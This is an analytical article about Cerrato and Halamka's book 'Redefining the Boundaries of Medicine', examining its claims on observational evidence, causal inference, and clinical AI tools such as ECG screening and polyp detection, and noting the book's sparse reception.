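# "Redefining the Boundaries of Medicine" by Paul Cerrato and John Halamka: its claims, the evidence and its reception

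## The book, its authors and its reception

*Redefining the Boundaries of Medicine: The High-Tech, High-Touch Path Into the Future* is a 2023 book by Paul Cerrato, a medical journalist, and John Halamka, an emergency physician who runs a technology business for Mayo Clinic, the nonprofit hospital system in Rochester, Minnesota. They argue that medicine has grown too timid about new ways of delivering care, and that artificial intelligence, shared patient data and treatment at home can improve care, provided that doctors keep empathy and personal care at the centre of their work. They call this combination of advanced technology and personal care "high-tech, high-touch".

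Mayo Clinic Press, the hospital system's publishing house, released the book on 4 April 2023 as a 200-page hardcover. The retailer Target gives a list price of $50 and files the book under health care issues. An audiobook of about six hours followed in August, according to the seller Downpour. The publisher addresses "the profession", which suggests doctors and the people who run hospitals, but the authors do not write only for specialists. In the preface to their previous book, published in advance as *When Technology, Policy, and the Urgency to Change Converge*, they assumed that many readers had no background in statistics or data science.

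### The authors and their employer

Halamka trained in emergency medicine and in medical informatics, the study of how clinicians record and use information. He spent 20 years as chief information officer of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, and became head of Mayo Clinic Platform in 2020. He also helped the George W. Bush and Obama administrations plan their health information strategies.

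Cerrato came to the subject through the trade press, where he edited *InformationWeek Healthcare* and was executive editor of *Contemporary OB/GYN*. He has more than 40 years' experience as a journalist, research analyst, clinician and educator. He is senior research analyst and communications specialist at Mayo Clinic Platform, and by 2026 he was also a professor at Northeastern University. The publisher stresses the pair's long experience, but gives it as a "collective 100 years" in one paragraph and a combined 80 in another.

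Cerrato and Halamka had written together for years before this book. Apple Books lists five earlier titles under Cerrato's name, starting in 2016, and a Health Podcast Network notice, *John Halamka, MD and Paul Cerrato Part 1* (2023), describes this one as their sixth together. Their previous book, *The Digital Reconstruction of Healthcare* (2021), covered telemedicine, hospital care at home, machine learning and when a correlation implies a cause. In its preface they criticised technology enthusiasts for "magical thinking" and said the cultural and financial causes of a failing health system were beyond the book's scope. The 2023 book is broader, covering poverty, racism and the spiritual side of medicine.

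Mayo Clinic Platform, a business that Mayo Clinic launched in 2019, gives developers and hospitals access to patient records without names or other identifying details, and to tools for building and testing AI. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Our Platform* describes how a customer explores an idea in the data, builds a model with advice from clinicians, installs it in a hospital's systems and keeps monitoring its performance. Start-ups can enter through its Accelerate programme, which 97 companies have completed. Another programme assesses outside companies' products and helps bring them into the hospitals of Mayo's care network. Fierce Healthcare's *New Mayo Clinic program to qualify, integrate digital health offerings* reported that 28 developers used the Platform during 2023.

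The business has grown since the book came out. The American Hospital Association's *Mayo Clinic Unveils Global Data and Insights Platform* describes a service for hospitals that lack the data or the analysts to build such tools themselves, and presents it as part of a wider move by academic medical centres into digital services. In November 2026 the Platform launched a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions about diagnosis and care in more than 35 specialties (Vaidya and Hughes, *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*, 2026).

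The authors' employer published the book and sells tools of the kind they recommend in it. Neither the authors nor Mayo Clinic hides this. Mayo Clinic Press names the Platform in its description of the book, presents the authors' jobs there as a reason to trust them, and puts the proceeds into research and education at Mayo Clinic. The interest still matters when the authors vouch for a particular product, especially Mayo's own service for validating algorithms. Their next book, *Transform* (Cerrato and Halamka, 2025), continues the argument with the Platform as its main subject.

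### The argument in outline

Mayo Clinic Press opens its description of the book by complaining that the medical profession has become "timid and reluctant to explore new care delivery models". The book's "guiding premise" is that rethinking the way doctors practise will improve health outcomes, and that technology is central to the change. Much of the rethinking concerns personalisation. Cerrato and Halamka want care to reflect each person's genetic and environmental risks, where a doctor might now give everyone with the same diagnosis the same treatment. Digital tools would supply a "topographical map" for each patient to follow.

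In an April 2026 column, also titled *Redefining the Boundaries of Medicine*, Halamka and Cerrato described what had moved them to write the book. They recalled the old Apple advertisement praising misfits and troublemakers, and said they had had such thoughts in mind. They then reprinted the book's full foreword by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who holds a medical degree and a doctorate.

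In his foreword, Horvitz describes Cerrato and Halamka's goal as an "Evidence-Based Medicine 2.0". Evidence-based medicine is a movement, now more than thirty years old, that asks doctors to base decisions on published research rather than habit or seniority. Its followers usually rank randomized trials above other kinds of study. According to Horvitz, the new version adds methods to the old one, and the book presents case studies of machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples), causal inference (estimating causes and effects from data), and new ways to use clinical trial findings.

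Horvitz also lists the difficulties that Cerrato and Halamka take up. Medical data are often poor, and a model that predicts well in one setting may become unreliable when the setting changes. There are also ethical, regulatory and privacy problems, which they hope to manage through oversight, standards and safeguards. According to Horvitz, they address the "high-touch" half of the subtitle by discussing how computing could help with poverty, racism and environmental harm as causes of illness, and by insisting that technology is no substitute for "empathy, compassion and gratitude".

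Two months after the book was published, Halamka and Cerrato (2023) cited it in *Expertise Can Wear Many Faces* for the point that patients could not find their way through complex medical problems without experts. They spent the rest of the column on the failings of experts, arguing that a dogmatic specialist can keep a new idea out of print because specialists act as gatekeepers and peer reviewers for the leading journals. They want medicine to make room for patients, citizen scientists and independent scholars, and to pay for experiments outside the mainstream. Their example is a scheme at the journal *BMJ Health and Care Informatics* that lets patients and carers write and review papers.

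This claim is in tension with the authors' demand for well-tested AI. Openness to unconventional ideas lets in more bad ones along with the good, and someone then has to sort them. The column offers tolerance and humility but no rule for deciding when an unorthodox idea should be adopted in practice. Readers have to look for one in what the authors say about evidence.

The book's thesis, as the publisher summarizes it, is hard to dispute. Few people would oppose accurate, ethical AI, and the forecast that rethinking medicine will improve outcomes cannot be proved wrong until someone specifies which change, for which patients, compared with what. The disagreements are over narrower questions, such as whether doctors can rely on ordinary health records where no trial exists, and whether patients fare better when their doctors use an accurate algorithm. It is also disputed how many hospital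 patients could safely stay at home instead, and who should check the software.

Cerrato and Halamka have also argued these points elsewhere. Mayo Clinic Press lists nine items of "supporting content" for the book, including essays on causality and on technology and spirituality, a podcast, and a 2022 journal article proposing a system to evaluate the fairness and accuracy of algorithms. The journal articles on the list appeared between 2020 and 2022, before the book. Halamka has also given interviews, in which he speaks for himself and often discusses Mayo's current projects. A companion article or interview is good evidence of what its author believes, but weaker evidence of what the two men wrote in the book, where they may have put the point more carefully or left it out.

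### Reception

Few people have publicly assessed the book. Searches for reviews in medical and informatics journals, Doody's (a review service for health science books) and the trade press found none, though one may exist.

The book's most visible praise comes from its own foreword, in which Horvitz calls it "timely and captivating". Target prints this as its only review quotation, but people write forewords by invitation, so it is an endorsement and not a review. Microsoft and Mayo Clinic have since partnered to build a frontier medical AI model, as Olsen reported in *Mayo's latest AI bet* (2026). That news came three years after the book and is no reason to doubt Horvitz's sincerity.

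Eric Topol, a cardiologist who wrote *Deep Medicine*, a book on AI in health care, mentioned *Redefining the Boundaries of Medicine* while introducing Halamka on his podcast. Chartable dates the episode to August 2023. Topol then asked about Mayo's work on AI, and neither man returned to the book. The interview is useful for Halamka's views on AI tools and care at home, but not as an assessment of the book.

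Other coverage was promotional. In March 2023 the broadcaster Justin Barnes interviewed both authors about the book in two parts on his health technology show, and Health Podcast Network told listeners they could preorder it. Barnes invited them back two years later to discuss their new book, *Transform*, and the notes in Health IT Answers' *Announcing their New Book Transform* called them "longtime friends of the show".

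Very few ordinary readers left public ratings or reviews. In January 2026, Goodreads showed three five-star ratings, two four-star ratings and three short reviews. In March 2026, Audible had no reviews of the audiobook. The Goodreads average of 4.6 stars is very weak evidence of the book's quality because it comes from only five people, and people who choose to rate a specialist book tend to have liked the idea of it already.

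The readers' comments are more informative than the star ratings because they come from outside Mayo and Microsoft. One reader admired the book's balance, noting that Cerrato and Halamka acknowledge past harms and future risks and explain how health care reached its present state before turning to new approaches. The same reader added that they only touch on barriers such as payment rules, misaligned incentives and systemic bias, and that their main aim is to show the "art of the possible". Another found each chapter thoughtful and practical but the whole "a little disjointed", like a collection of "random musings". The third was glad to see a forward-looking book take the spiritual and social sides of health seriously. If the first reader is right, the brief treatment of barriers is a real weakness in a book about changing medicine, because a hospital may want to adopt a new model of care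 but have no way to get paid for it.

### Terms for judging the claims

An algorithm here is a computer model that predicts, detects or recommends something about a patient. It might, for example, estimate the chance of heart failure from an electrocardiogram. Developers build the model from the records of past patients, and it can pick up patterns that hold only in those records. To guard against this, the developers, or preferably someone else, validate the algorithm by testing it on patients whose data was not used to build it. A test at a different hospital is harder to pass than one on unused records from the same hospital, because the patients, equipment and staff habits differ.

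Two numbers usually summarise the result: sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Both can be high even when most of the people flagged are healthy. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each. It will flag 45 of the 50 sick people and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so about two in every three people flagged are healthy. An algorithm may also systematically perform worse, or have worse consequences, for one group of patients than for others, which researchers call algorithmic bias.

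An algorithm can be accurate without improving anyone's health. To learn whether an algorithm or a drug helps, researchers must compare patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors did not. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign patients to these two groups by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and treatment. With enough patients, luck is unlikely to explain a large difference in results.

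In an observational study, researchers compare patients who happened to receive different treatments, rather than assigning the treatments themselves. They often use real-world data, which hospitals and insurers record during ordinary care. Such studies are quicker and cheaper than trials and can cover far more people. Their weakness is that a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome, can create a misleading link between the two.

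A confounder can make a useless drug appear to cut deaths by more than half. In an invented example, a disease kills 10% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones, and doctors prefer to give the drug, which has no effect, to milder cases. Of 100 patients who take it, 80 have mild disease and 20 severe, so 18 die (8 mild cases and 10 severe). Of 100 patients who don't take it, 20 have mild disease and 80 severe, so 42 die (2 mild cases and 40 severe).

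An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can compare patients who were equally ill, and the apparent benefit disappears. If nobody recorded severity, the analyst can't make this correction, and a larger database will only make the wrong answer look more precise. Causal inference methods estimate the effect of an action from data, given stated assumptions about what causes what. They often assume that the records contain every confounder that matters.

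## Evidence beyond randomized trials

Cerrato and Halamka want doctors to draw on other evidence besides randomized trials. Their book divides medicine into three ages, which they had outlined in *Making the Learning Health System a Sustainable Reality* shortly before the book's release. In "Medicine Past", doctors had few instruments, relied on expert opinion and expected patients to defer to them. "Medicine Present", or evidence-based medicine 1.0, rests on trials and statistics. "Medicine Future", which Horvitz calls 2.0 in the foreword, uses trials alongside observational studies and the records of past patients.

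### The case for going beyond trials

Halamka and Cerrato start their argument with the failings of experts. In *Broadening the Approach to Evidence-Based Medicine*, a column about the book, they recall that panels of specialists used to pool their experience in official-sounding statements, which textbooks then repeated. They cite a study that compared experts' advice on heart attacks with the results of trials. The experts were slow to recommend treatments that worked, and some kept recommending treatments that did nothing to prevent deaths or were potentially harmful.

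Trials corrected such errors but have their own limits. In *Causality in Medicine* (2021), an essay the publisher lists as supporting content for the book, Cerrato and Halamka point out that trials are often very expensive and that researchers cannot ethically assign people to something likely to harm them. Trials also tend to exclude patients who have a second illness. In a 2025 column, *Reexamining the Evidence Behind Evidence-Based Medicine, Part 1*, they write that trials of treatments for asthma, hay fever and chronic lung disease have represented only 5–10% of the patients doctors see in routine care. A trial with too few patients can also miss a real benefit, which is called a Type II error.

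The best point in their favour is that doctors have to treat patients excluded from trials anyway. Where no trial exists, the alternative to a careful study of health records is usually a colleague's opinion, the weaknesses of which Cerrato and Halamka have already explained.

Cerrato and Halamka exaggerate the contrast with existing practice, though. A year before the book, Mohammad Hassan Murad of Mayo Clinic published an article titled *Evidence-based medicine has already adapted and is very much alive*. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, lets reviewers upgrade an observational study if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. Cerrato and Halamka acknowledge this in their 2025 column, citing a 2008 article by GRADE's developers.

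Halamka and Cerrato's call for ideas from outside the profession is easier to accept because it concerns the source of research questions, not the methods for answering them. They quote two supporters of the *BMJ Health and Care Informatics* scheme, who say that patient reviewers ask for more detail about a study's design and notice jargon that other readers would not understand. A patient might report that a drug works better at night, but researchers would still have to test that hypothesis.

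### Signs of a causal link

For judging an observational study, Cerrato and Halamka offer five criteria, much like those that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. A link between a suspected cause and an effect is more credible if:

- it is strong
- the cause comes before the effect
- a larger dose has a larger effect
- a plausible biological mechanism connects the two
- independent researchers find the same link

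Cerrato and Halamka use lead poisoning as their model case. If children with more lead in their blood have worse learning difficulties, and laboratory work shows how lead damages nerves, the case for a causal link is much stronger than it would be from the correlation alone.

But a confounder can satisfy most of these criteria. Cerrato and Halamka give the example of an imaginary study in which people who take a lot of vitamin C get less lung cancer, because health-conscious people take vitamins and avoid smoking. That link could be strong, and it could grow with the dose if the most health-conscious people take the most vitamin C. It could also appear in every country where people have similar habits, and someone could probably think of a mechanism. The criteria help to rank suspected causes, and Cerrato and Halamka say only that meeting all of them "suggests" a cause.

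### Causal inference and the smoking example

Cerrato and Halamka make a much bolder claim for causal inference, which they say "can actually establish causality". They mean the methods of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose notation distinguishes observation from intervention. P(L|D) is the probability of outcome L among people who took drug D, while P(L|do(D)) is the probability of L if everyone were to take it.

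The earlier invented example of a useless drug shows the difference. Of the patients who took the drug, 18% died, against 42% of those who didn't. But half of the 200 patients had mild disease and half had severe. If all of them had taken the drug, 10 patients with mild disease and 50 with severe disease would have died, which is 30%. The death rate would also have been 30% if none had taken it.

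Cerrato and Halamka write the test for a cause as P(L|do(D)) > P(Y), which mixes two symbols for the outcome, L (a longer life) on the left and Y on the right. Writing L on both sides would not fully correct the test, because they describe the right-hand term as the probability in the placebo group, while P(L) covers the whole population, including people who already take the drug. The correct test is P(L|do(D)) > P(L|do(not D)), which compares everyone taking the drug with no one taking it. The two tests can give different results if doctors already give a drug only to the patients it helps, because giving it to everyone may then be worse than current practice but still better than giving it to no one.

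Their main example is smoking. For decades, people who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer could suggest that some gene both made people smoke and gave them cancer. Researchers couldn't adjust for a gene they hadn't measured. Pearl's solution, the front-door criterion, is to measure something that lies between the cause and the effect, in this case tar in the lungs. An analyst estimates how much smoking increases tar and how much tar increases cancer, then combines the two.

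Cerrato and Halamka don't work through the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that half of all people smoke and that the other figures, also invented, are as follows.

| | Share with tar | Cancer risk with tar | Cancer risk without tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 95% | 20% | 10% |
| Non-smokers | 5% | 12% | 2% |

A plain comparison finds cancer in 19.5% of smokers (0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 10%) and 2.5% of non-smokers (0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2%). The gap is 17 points, but the gene may be responsible for some of it. The front-door formula is meant to remove that part:

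P(c|do(s)) = Σₜ P(t|s) Σₛ′ P(c|s′,t) P(s′)

Here c is cancer, s is the smoking habit the analyst imagines imposing on everyone, and t is the presence or absence of tar. The symbol s′ stands for people's actual habits, so the inner sum averages over smokers and non-smokers. It is 16% for people with tar (the average of 20% and 12%) and 6% for people without tar (the average of 10% and 2%).

The outer sum weights these two risks by how common tar would be. If everyone smoked, 95% would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.95 × 16% + 0.05 × 6% = 15.5%. If no one smoked, the rate would be 0.05 × 16% + 0.95 × 6% = 6.5%. On this calculation, smoking causes 9 points of the 17-point gap, and the gene explains the other 8.

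The answer is reliable only if its assumptions hold, and *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) sets them out for this example. Smoking must cause cancer only through tar. No unmeasured factor may influence both smoking and tar, or both tar and cancer. The data must also include some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it, or half the risks in the table would be missing.

Dropping the first assumption is enough to change the result. In the table, the cancer rate is 8 percentage points higher among smokers than among non-smokers with the same tar status. The formula attributes those 8 points to the gene because smoking is assumed to cause cancer only through tar. If no such gene exists and smoke also damages the lungs in ways unrelated to tar, the table could look exactly the same, but smoking would cause all 17 points.

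The economist Guido Imbens reviews these problems with this example in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019). The statistician David Freedman objected that the gene might also affect tar, that smoking might cause cancer by other routes, and that nobody can accurately measure tar in the lungs of living people. Imbens adds that a person's workplace might affect both tar and cancer. He quotes Pearl's reply, "I have no quarrel with Freedman's criticism in this particular example."

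Analysts cannot check the front-door method's key assumptions using only the treatment, the intermediate factor and the outcome. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022) showed in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* that a suitable fourth variable sometimes makes a test possible, though that test also needs assumptions. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) reports that researchers have so far applied the method to few real problems and that interest in it has recently revived.

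Causal inference can show what follows from the data if certain causal assumptions are true, but researchers still have to defend those assumptions, so it cannot establish causality in the way Cerrato and Halamka claim. Stating the assumptions is useful because critics can see exactly what to dispute. But the need for them undermines Cerrato and Halamka's claim that the method would have refuted the tobacco lobbyists of the 1950s and 1960s. A lobbyist willing to propose a hidden gene for smoking could just as easily have said that the gene affected tar. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) reports Freedman's view that carefully designed population studies, not models of this kind, refuted the gene theory.

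### The clopidogrel example

Cerrato and Halamka's practical example of learning from records comes from Atropos Health, a company that works with Mayo Clinic Platform and uses its data. A doctor sends in a question, and Atropos finds similar past patients and reports what happened to them. Cerrato and Halamka describe a user who asked whether clopidogrel, a drug that helps prevent blood clots, improved survival in patients aged 55 to 70 with raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

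Atropos searched one health system's records for patients who had high blood pressure and high cholesterol and were taking statins. It found 798 who had received clopidogrel and 4,433 who had not. Its analysts used a large number of recorded details to estimate each patient's chance of getting clopidogrel, then matched patients who had received it with those who had not but had a similar chance. They found no difference in survival between the matched groups.

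CURE, a randomized trial, had reached a more favourable result. In *Effects of Clopidogrel in Addition to Aspirin*, Yusuf, Zhao and colleagues (2001) assigned 12,562 patients to take clopidogrel or a placebo along with aspirin. *Optimal treatment of patients with NSTE-ACS in the Dutch health care system* reports that 9.3% of the clopidogrel group died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 11.4% of the placebo group. Clopidogrel also raised the rate of major bleeding from 2.7% to 3.7%.

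The two results are compatible. Atropos counted only deaths, whereas CURE's main outcome included heart attacks and strokes, which a drug can prevent without measurably affecting survival. The patients also differed. The American College of Cardiology's *Clopidogrel in Unstable angina to prevent Recurrent Events* (2010) reports that CURE enrolled people admitted to hospital within 24 hours of their first symptoms and excluded, among others, those with severe heart failure or a high risk of bleeding. Troponin can also rise because of kidney disease or a serious infection, and doctors would have had little reason to give those patients clopidogrel. The 4,433 untreated patients may include many such people, along with some who received a rival drug.

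The Atropos study was also small for its purpose. Halamka and Cerrato give no death rates, but if 6% of patients died and Atropos matched each treated patient with one untreated patient, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points either way. That is more than the entire 2.1-point benefit in CURE, so the study could miss a benefit of that size, which is the Type II error for which they criticise trials. A doctor would be mistaken to withhold clopidogrel from a patient like those in CURE because the Atropos study found "no difference".

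### How often database studies match trials

One example cannot settle how far to trust health records, so a better test is to check whether database studies give the same answers as trials on many questions. The US Food and Drug Administration funded such a test, called RCT-DUPLICATE. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reported its main results in the same month the book was published.

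They chose 32 drug trials that looked possible to imitate with insurance claims, and registered a detailed plan for each before comparing outcomes. For each trial, they found patients in up to three US databases who would have qualified. They matched people starting one drug with people starting the other on more than 100 characteristics, then compared the two groups' outcomes.

The correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. In 66% of cases, the database estimate fell within the trial's margin of error. Agreement was better for the 16 trials whose design Wang and Schneeweiss could copy closely, with a correlation of 0.93 and 88% of estimates within the margin. For the other 16, the figures were 0.53 and 50%. Wang and Schneeweiss did not define "closely" until after they had encountered the difficulties, so the difference is only suggestive.

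Some of the failures were serious. In the SAVOR-TIMI trial, a diabetes drug made no difference to heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, but the database study found a 19% reduction. Differences in patients' wealth probably explain this, because the researchers had to compare an expensive new drug with a cheap old one, and insurance claims contain little about income or education. In the IMPACT trial, a treatment for chronic lung disease reduced flare-ups by 15%, while the database study found a 13% increase. Many patients in that trial had to stop an existing treatment when they joined, which rarely happens in ordinary care, so the two studies partly measured different effects.

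Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, found that three such differences in design explained most of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE: stopping an existing treatment, using drugs with a delayed effect, and starting drugs in hospital. The last difference is relevant to clopidogrel. The project included three trials of similar drugs after heart attacks and related emergencies. Because insurance claims don't record drugs given in hospital, the researchers could follow only patients who had survived to go home, and so missed the early days when the drugs probably provided much of their benefit. Hospital records like those Atropos uses may avoid this problem, but only if they show exactly when each patient got the drug.

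The project's team has since tried the harder task of predicting trial results before they were reported. In April 2026 they presented seven predictions at the Duke-Margolis Institute's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026). Six of the trials had results by then, and four of those six predictions fell within the trial's margin of error. The best prediction was for SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets in people with diabetes. In the raw records, the drug appeared to cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 46%. After adjustment for confounders the estimate was 15%, and the trial found 14%. In GRADE, a diabetes trial that shares its name with the rating system, the database study found no difference, but the trial found a 21% reduction.

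Agreement is weaker across the wider field. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 pairs of trials and database imitations from 49 studies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for close imitations. In 79% of pairs, the two results differed by no more than chance could explain, but small studies meet that standard easily because their margins of error are wide. Overall, the imitations did not tend to exaggerate or understate benefits. Agreement was lower in cancer research. In *Target trial emulation in oncology*, only 9 of 21 imitations met both of the review's criteria for agreement.

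Even these figures may be too favorable, because the researchers nearly always knew the trial's result before they began, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Doctors who consult health records because no trial exists have no such result to guide them. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite an earlier review of studies that used routine health data and were published before the matching trials. In 16 comparisons, those studies markedly overestimated how well treatments prevented deaths.

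The evidence supports Cerrato and Halamka's view that observational studies deserve a place in medical decisions. These studies work best when they compare two drugs that doctors prescribe to similar patients, and when the records show both the start of treatment and the outcome. The Atropos example instead compared patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, and those who took it probably started during an emergency.

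The RCT-DUPLICATE team has proposed a way to use such studies where no trial exists. Researchers first imitate a completed trial and compare their answer with the trial's. If the two are close enough, they apply the same data and methods to a related question, such as the drug's effect after knee surgery when the trial covered hip surgery. They then check whether their conclusion would still hold if the new answer were off by as much as the first. The method depends on the error being about the same for both questions, which the team calls an "untestable assumption" in its slides. Even so, the method would give hospitals a stricter standard than any in Cerrato and Halamka's columns.

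### Randomizing within ordinary care

In their 2025 columns, Cerrato and Halamka focus more on improving trials. In *Reexamining the Evidence Behind Evidence-Based Medicine, Part 2*, they suggest that AI could help reviewers grade studies. They cite a test in which two language models, both since superseded, agreed with human experts on 84.5% and 89.5% of judgements about bias in trials.

They also argue that AI can identify which patients benefit from a treatment. Their example is Look AHEAD, a trial of diet and exercise in about 5,000 overweight people with type 2 diabetes, which stopped early because the programme did not reduce heart attacks and strokes. Other researchers later reanalysed the trial using 1,000 decision trees and 84 patient characteristics. They concluded that the programme helped 85% of patients and harmed the other 15%, who had their diabetes under control but rated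 their general health as poor.

Cerrato and Halamka treat this as proof that the original conclusion was false, which is premature. For the effects in the two groups to cancel out, the average harm to the 15% would have to be almost six times the average benefit to the 85%. This is possible, but a search through 84 characteristics can also turn up patterns by chance, and a new trial would be needed to test whether this one is real.

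Their most persuasive example is a trial of aspirin, described in the first of the two columns. Researchers used electronic health records to find 15,076 people with cardiovascular disease at 20 centres and one health plan, then randomly assigned them to a low or a higher daily dose through the patients' online portals. They found no difference in deaths or in hospital stays for heart attack or stroke. Cerrato and Halamka are slightly imprecise when they recommend "randomly selecting" patients from records, because random selection makes a sample representative, while random assignment protects against confounders. Since the aspirin trial assigned patients at random and recruited them through ordinary care, it addresses much of Cerrato and Halamka's complaint about trials without relying on the assumptions that the smoking and clopidogrel examples need.

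## AI tools, care at home and human contact

In his August 2023 interview with Topol, Halamka made testable claims about heart tracings, cancer scans, chatbots and hospital treatment at home.

### Finding a weak heart

Topol began with a randomized trial of AI at Mayo Clinic, one of the few in the field. It concerned the electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. To measure how well the heart pumps, doctors instead use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that gives the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A low ejection fraction is treatable, but people can have one for years without symptoms, and scanning everybody would cost too much.

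Mayo's researchers gathered the records of patients who had received both an ECG and a scan. They fed the ECGs into a neural network, compared its estimates with the scan results, and repeatedly adjusted the network to reduce the errors. They did not specify which features of the tracing it should use. The finished algorithm estimates the probability of a weak heart from a new ECG and flags the patient if that probability is above a set threshold.

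The trial, called EAGLE, tested whether doctors who got these results would find more weak hearts. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports that 120 primary care teams were randomly assigned to see the algorithm's results or to work as usual. The teams' 22,641 patients had no known heart failure and were having an ECG anyway. When the algorithm flagged a patient, the doctor got an email suggesting an echocardiogram, and then reminders if they neither ordered one nor explained why not, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. The researchers counted new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days.

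| | Usual care | With AI results |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Echocardiogram, flagged patients | 38.1% | 49.6% |

Mayo Clinic's press release, *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*, reports five extra diagnoses for every 1,000 people screened. The alerts probably account for only about three of them. The algorithm flagged 60 of every 1,000 patients, and diagnoses among flagged patients rose by five percentage points, or about three extra diagnoses. The other two were in patients whose doctors received no alert, so chance or a difference between the teams is a more likely explanation for them.

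*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar alerts on 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan, which also found more weak hearts. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines these two trials with a smaller one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Diagnoses rose by 36%, or one extra for every 204 people screened. The paper rates the certainty of this result as high in its text and low in its table. The low rating is easier to defend, because the doctors knew which patients had AI results and the three trials differed in their patients and follow-up.

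Nobody has yet shown that the patients live longer or stay out of hospital. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, point out that neither the Mayo trial nor the Taiwanese one was designed to test this. In both, about half of the flagged patients had no further investigation. Those patients might benefit if clinics acted on the alerts, which improving the algorithm wouldn't achieve.

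False alarms are one reason a busy doctor might ignore an alert. Bollmann and colleagues describe a test of an algorithm that looks for signs of a weak heart in ECGs and has been cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In patients from four American health systems, it had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%, but only 30.5% of the people it flagged had a weak heart. It was much better at ruling the condition out, as 98.4% of the people it didn't flag were free of it. The software couldn't process about one ECG in eight. Some false alarms may be early warnings, since people whom Mayo's original algorithm flagged despite a normal scan were more likely to develop a weak heart later.

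When Topol asked whether Mayo now used the tool throughout its system, Halamka said yes and described his own case. He sometimes has a racing heartbeat and worried that he had an underlying disease. Colleagues sent him a wearable device to record his heart at home, and the algorithms estimated an ejection fraction of 70% and a 3% chance of developing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. He called the algorithms validated, but his device recorded from six angles, while the trials used the standard 12-lead ECG, which Bollmann and colleagues identify as the version with prospective evidence. He was also seeking reassurance about his own symptoms, whereas EAGLE tested whether alerts would lead doctors to patients they had overlooked.

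Most of Mayo's algorithms have not got as far as this one. Halamka said in CXOTalk's *Data and AI Improve Patient Outcomes at the Mayo Clinic* (2024) that about 30 of the roughly 200 algorithms Mayo had developed were in use.

### Polyps and old scans

Halamka gave Topol two more examples, both of which he said were still being studied. One was software that checks live colonoscopy video for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. He said that experts miss about 15% of small polyps and the software misses about 3%, so a doctor with the software is "five times better" than a doctor alone.

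That is true of missed polyps but not of polyps found. Out of 100 small polyps, Halamka's expert would find 85 and the machine 97, an improvement of 14%. The improvement in trials was larger. According to Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, the software raised detection by more than 20% across 40 randomized trials. A doctor who misses only 15% of polyps can't improve by that much, since finding all of them would be a gain of 18%. The trials therefore support Halamka's conclusion but don't confirm his figures, because either the doctors in them missed more polyps than his experts or the trials counted something else, such as patients with at least one growth.

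Finding more polyps doesn't necessarily prevent cancer, because most small polyps never become dangerous. Doctors who get used to the software may also become worse at finding polyps without it. Trials that compare colonoscopies with and without AI can't detect this decline. In 2025, Polish researchers compared doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after their clinics introduced AI, and found that detection had fallen. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in patients or workload could be part of the reason. Still, a hospital that buys the software should probably keep measuring how well its doctors find polyps without it.

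Halamka's other example was pancreatic cancer, which killed his father-in-law and is usually found too late. He said algorithms could detect it on abdominal scans two years before it became apparent. A 2026 study came close to this, according to Topol's *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*. AI detected 73% of hidden cancers and radiologists 39%, with a median lead of 475 days.

Halamka then asked whether hospitals would have a duty, once such tools had passed trials and won approval, to run them on thousands of old scans that doctors had read as normal. He left the question open. The answer depends largely on how many false alarms the tools raise. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a hospital reruns 100,000 scans, 50 of which contain a hidden cancer, and the algorithm catches 73% of cancers and clears 95% of healthy people. It would find about 37 cancers and alarm nearly 5,000 people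 who don't have one. If it cleared 99.9% of healthy people, there would be about 100 false alarms, and the duty would be much easier to defend.

### Diagnosis by language models

Halamka was more cautious about generative AI. He told Topol that generated text is much harder to grade than a disease prediction, which is right or wrong depending on whether the patient has the disease. He was happy for a model to draft emails for doctors to edit, as Mayo was already doing, or to explain a complicated condition in simple English. But he thought differential diagnosis, the listing and ranking of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, was "not quite ready yet".

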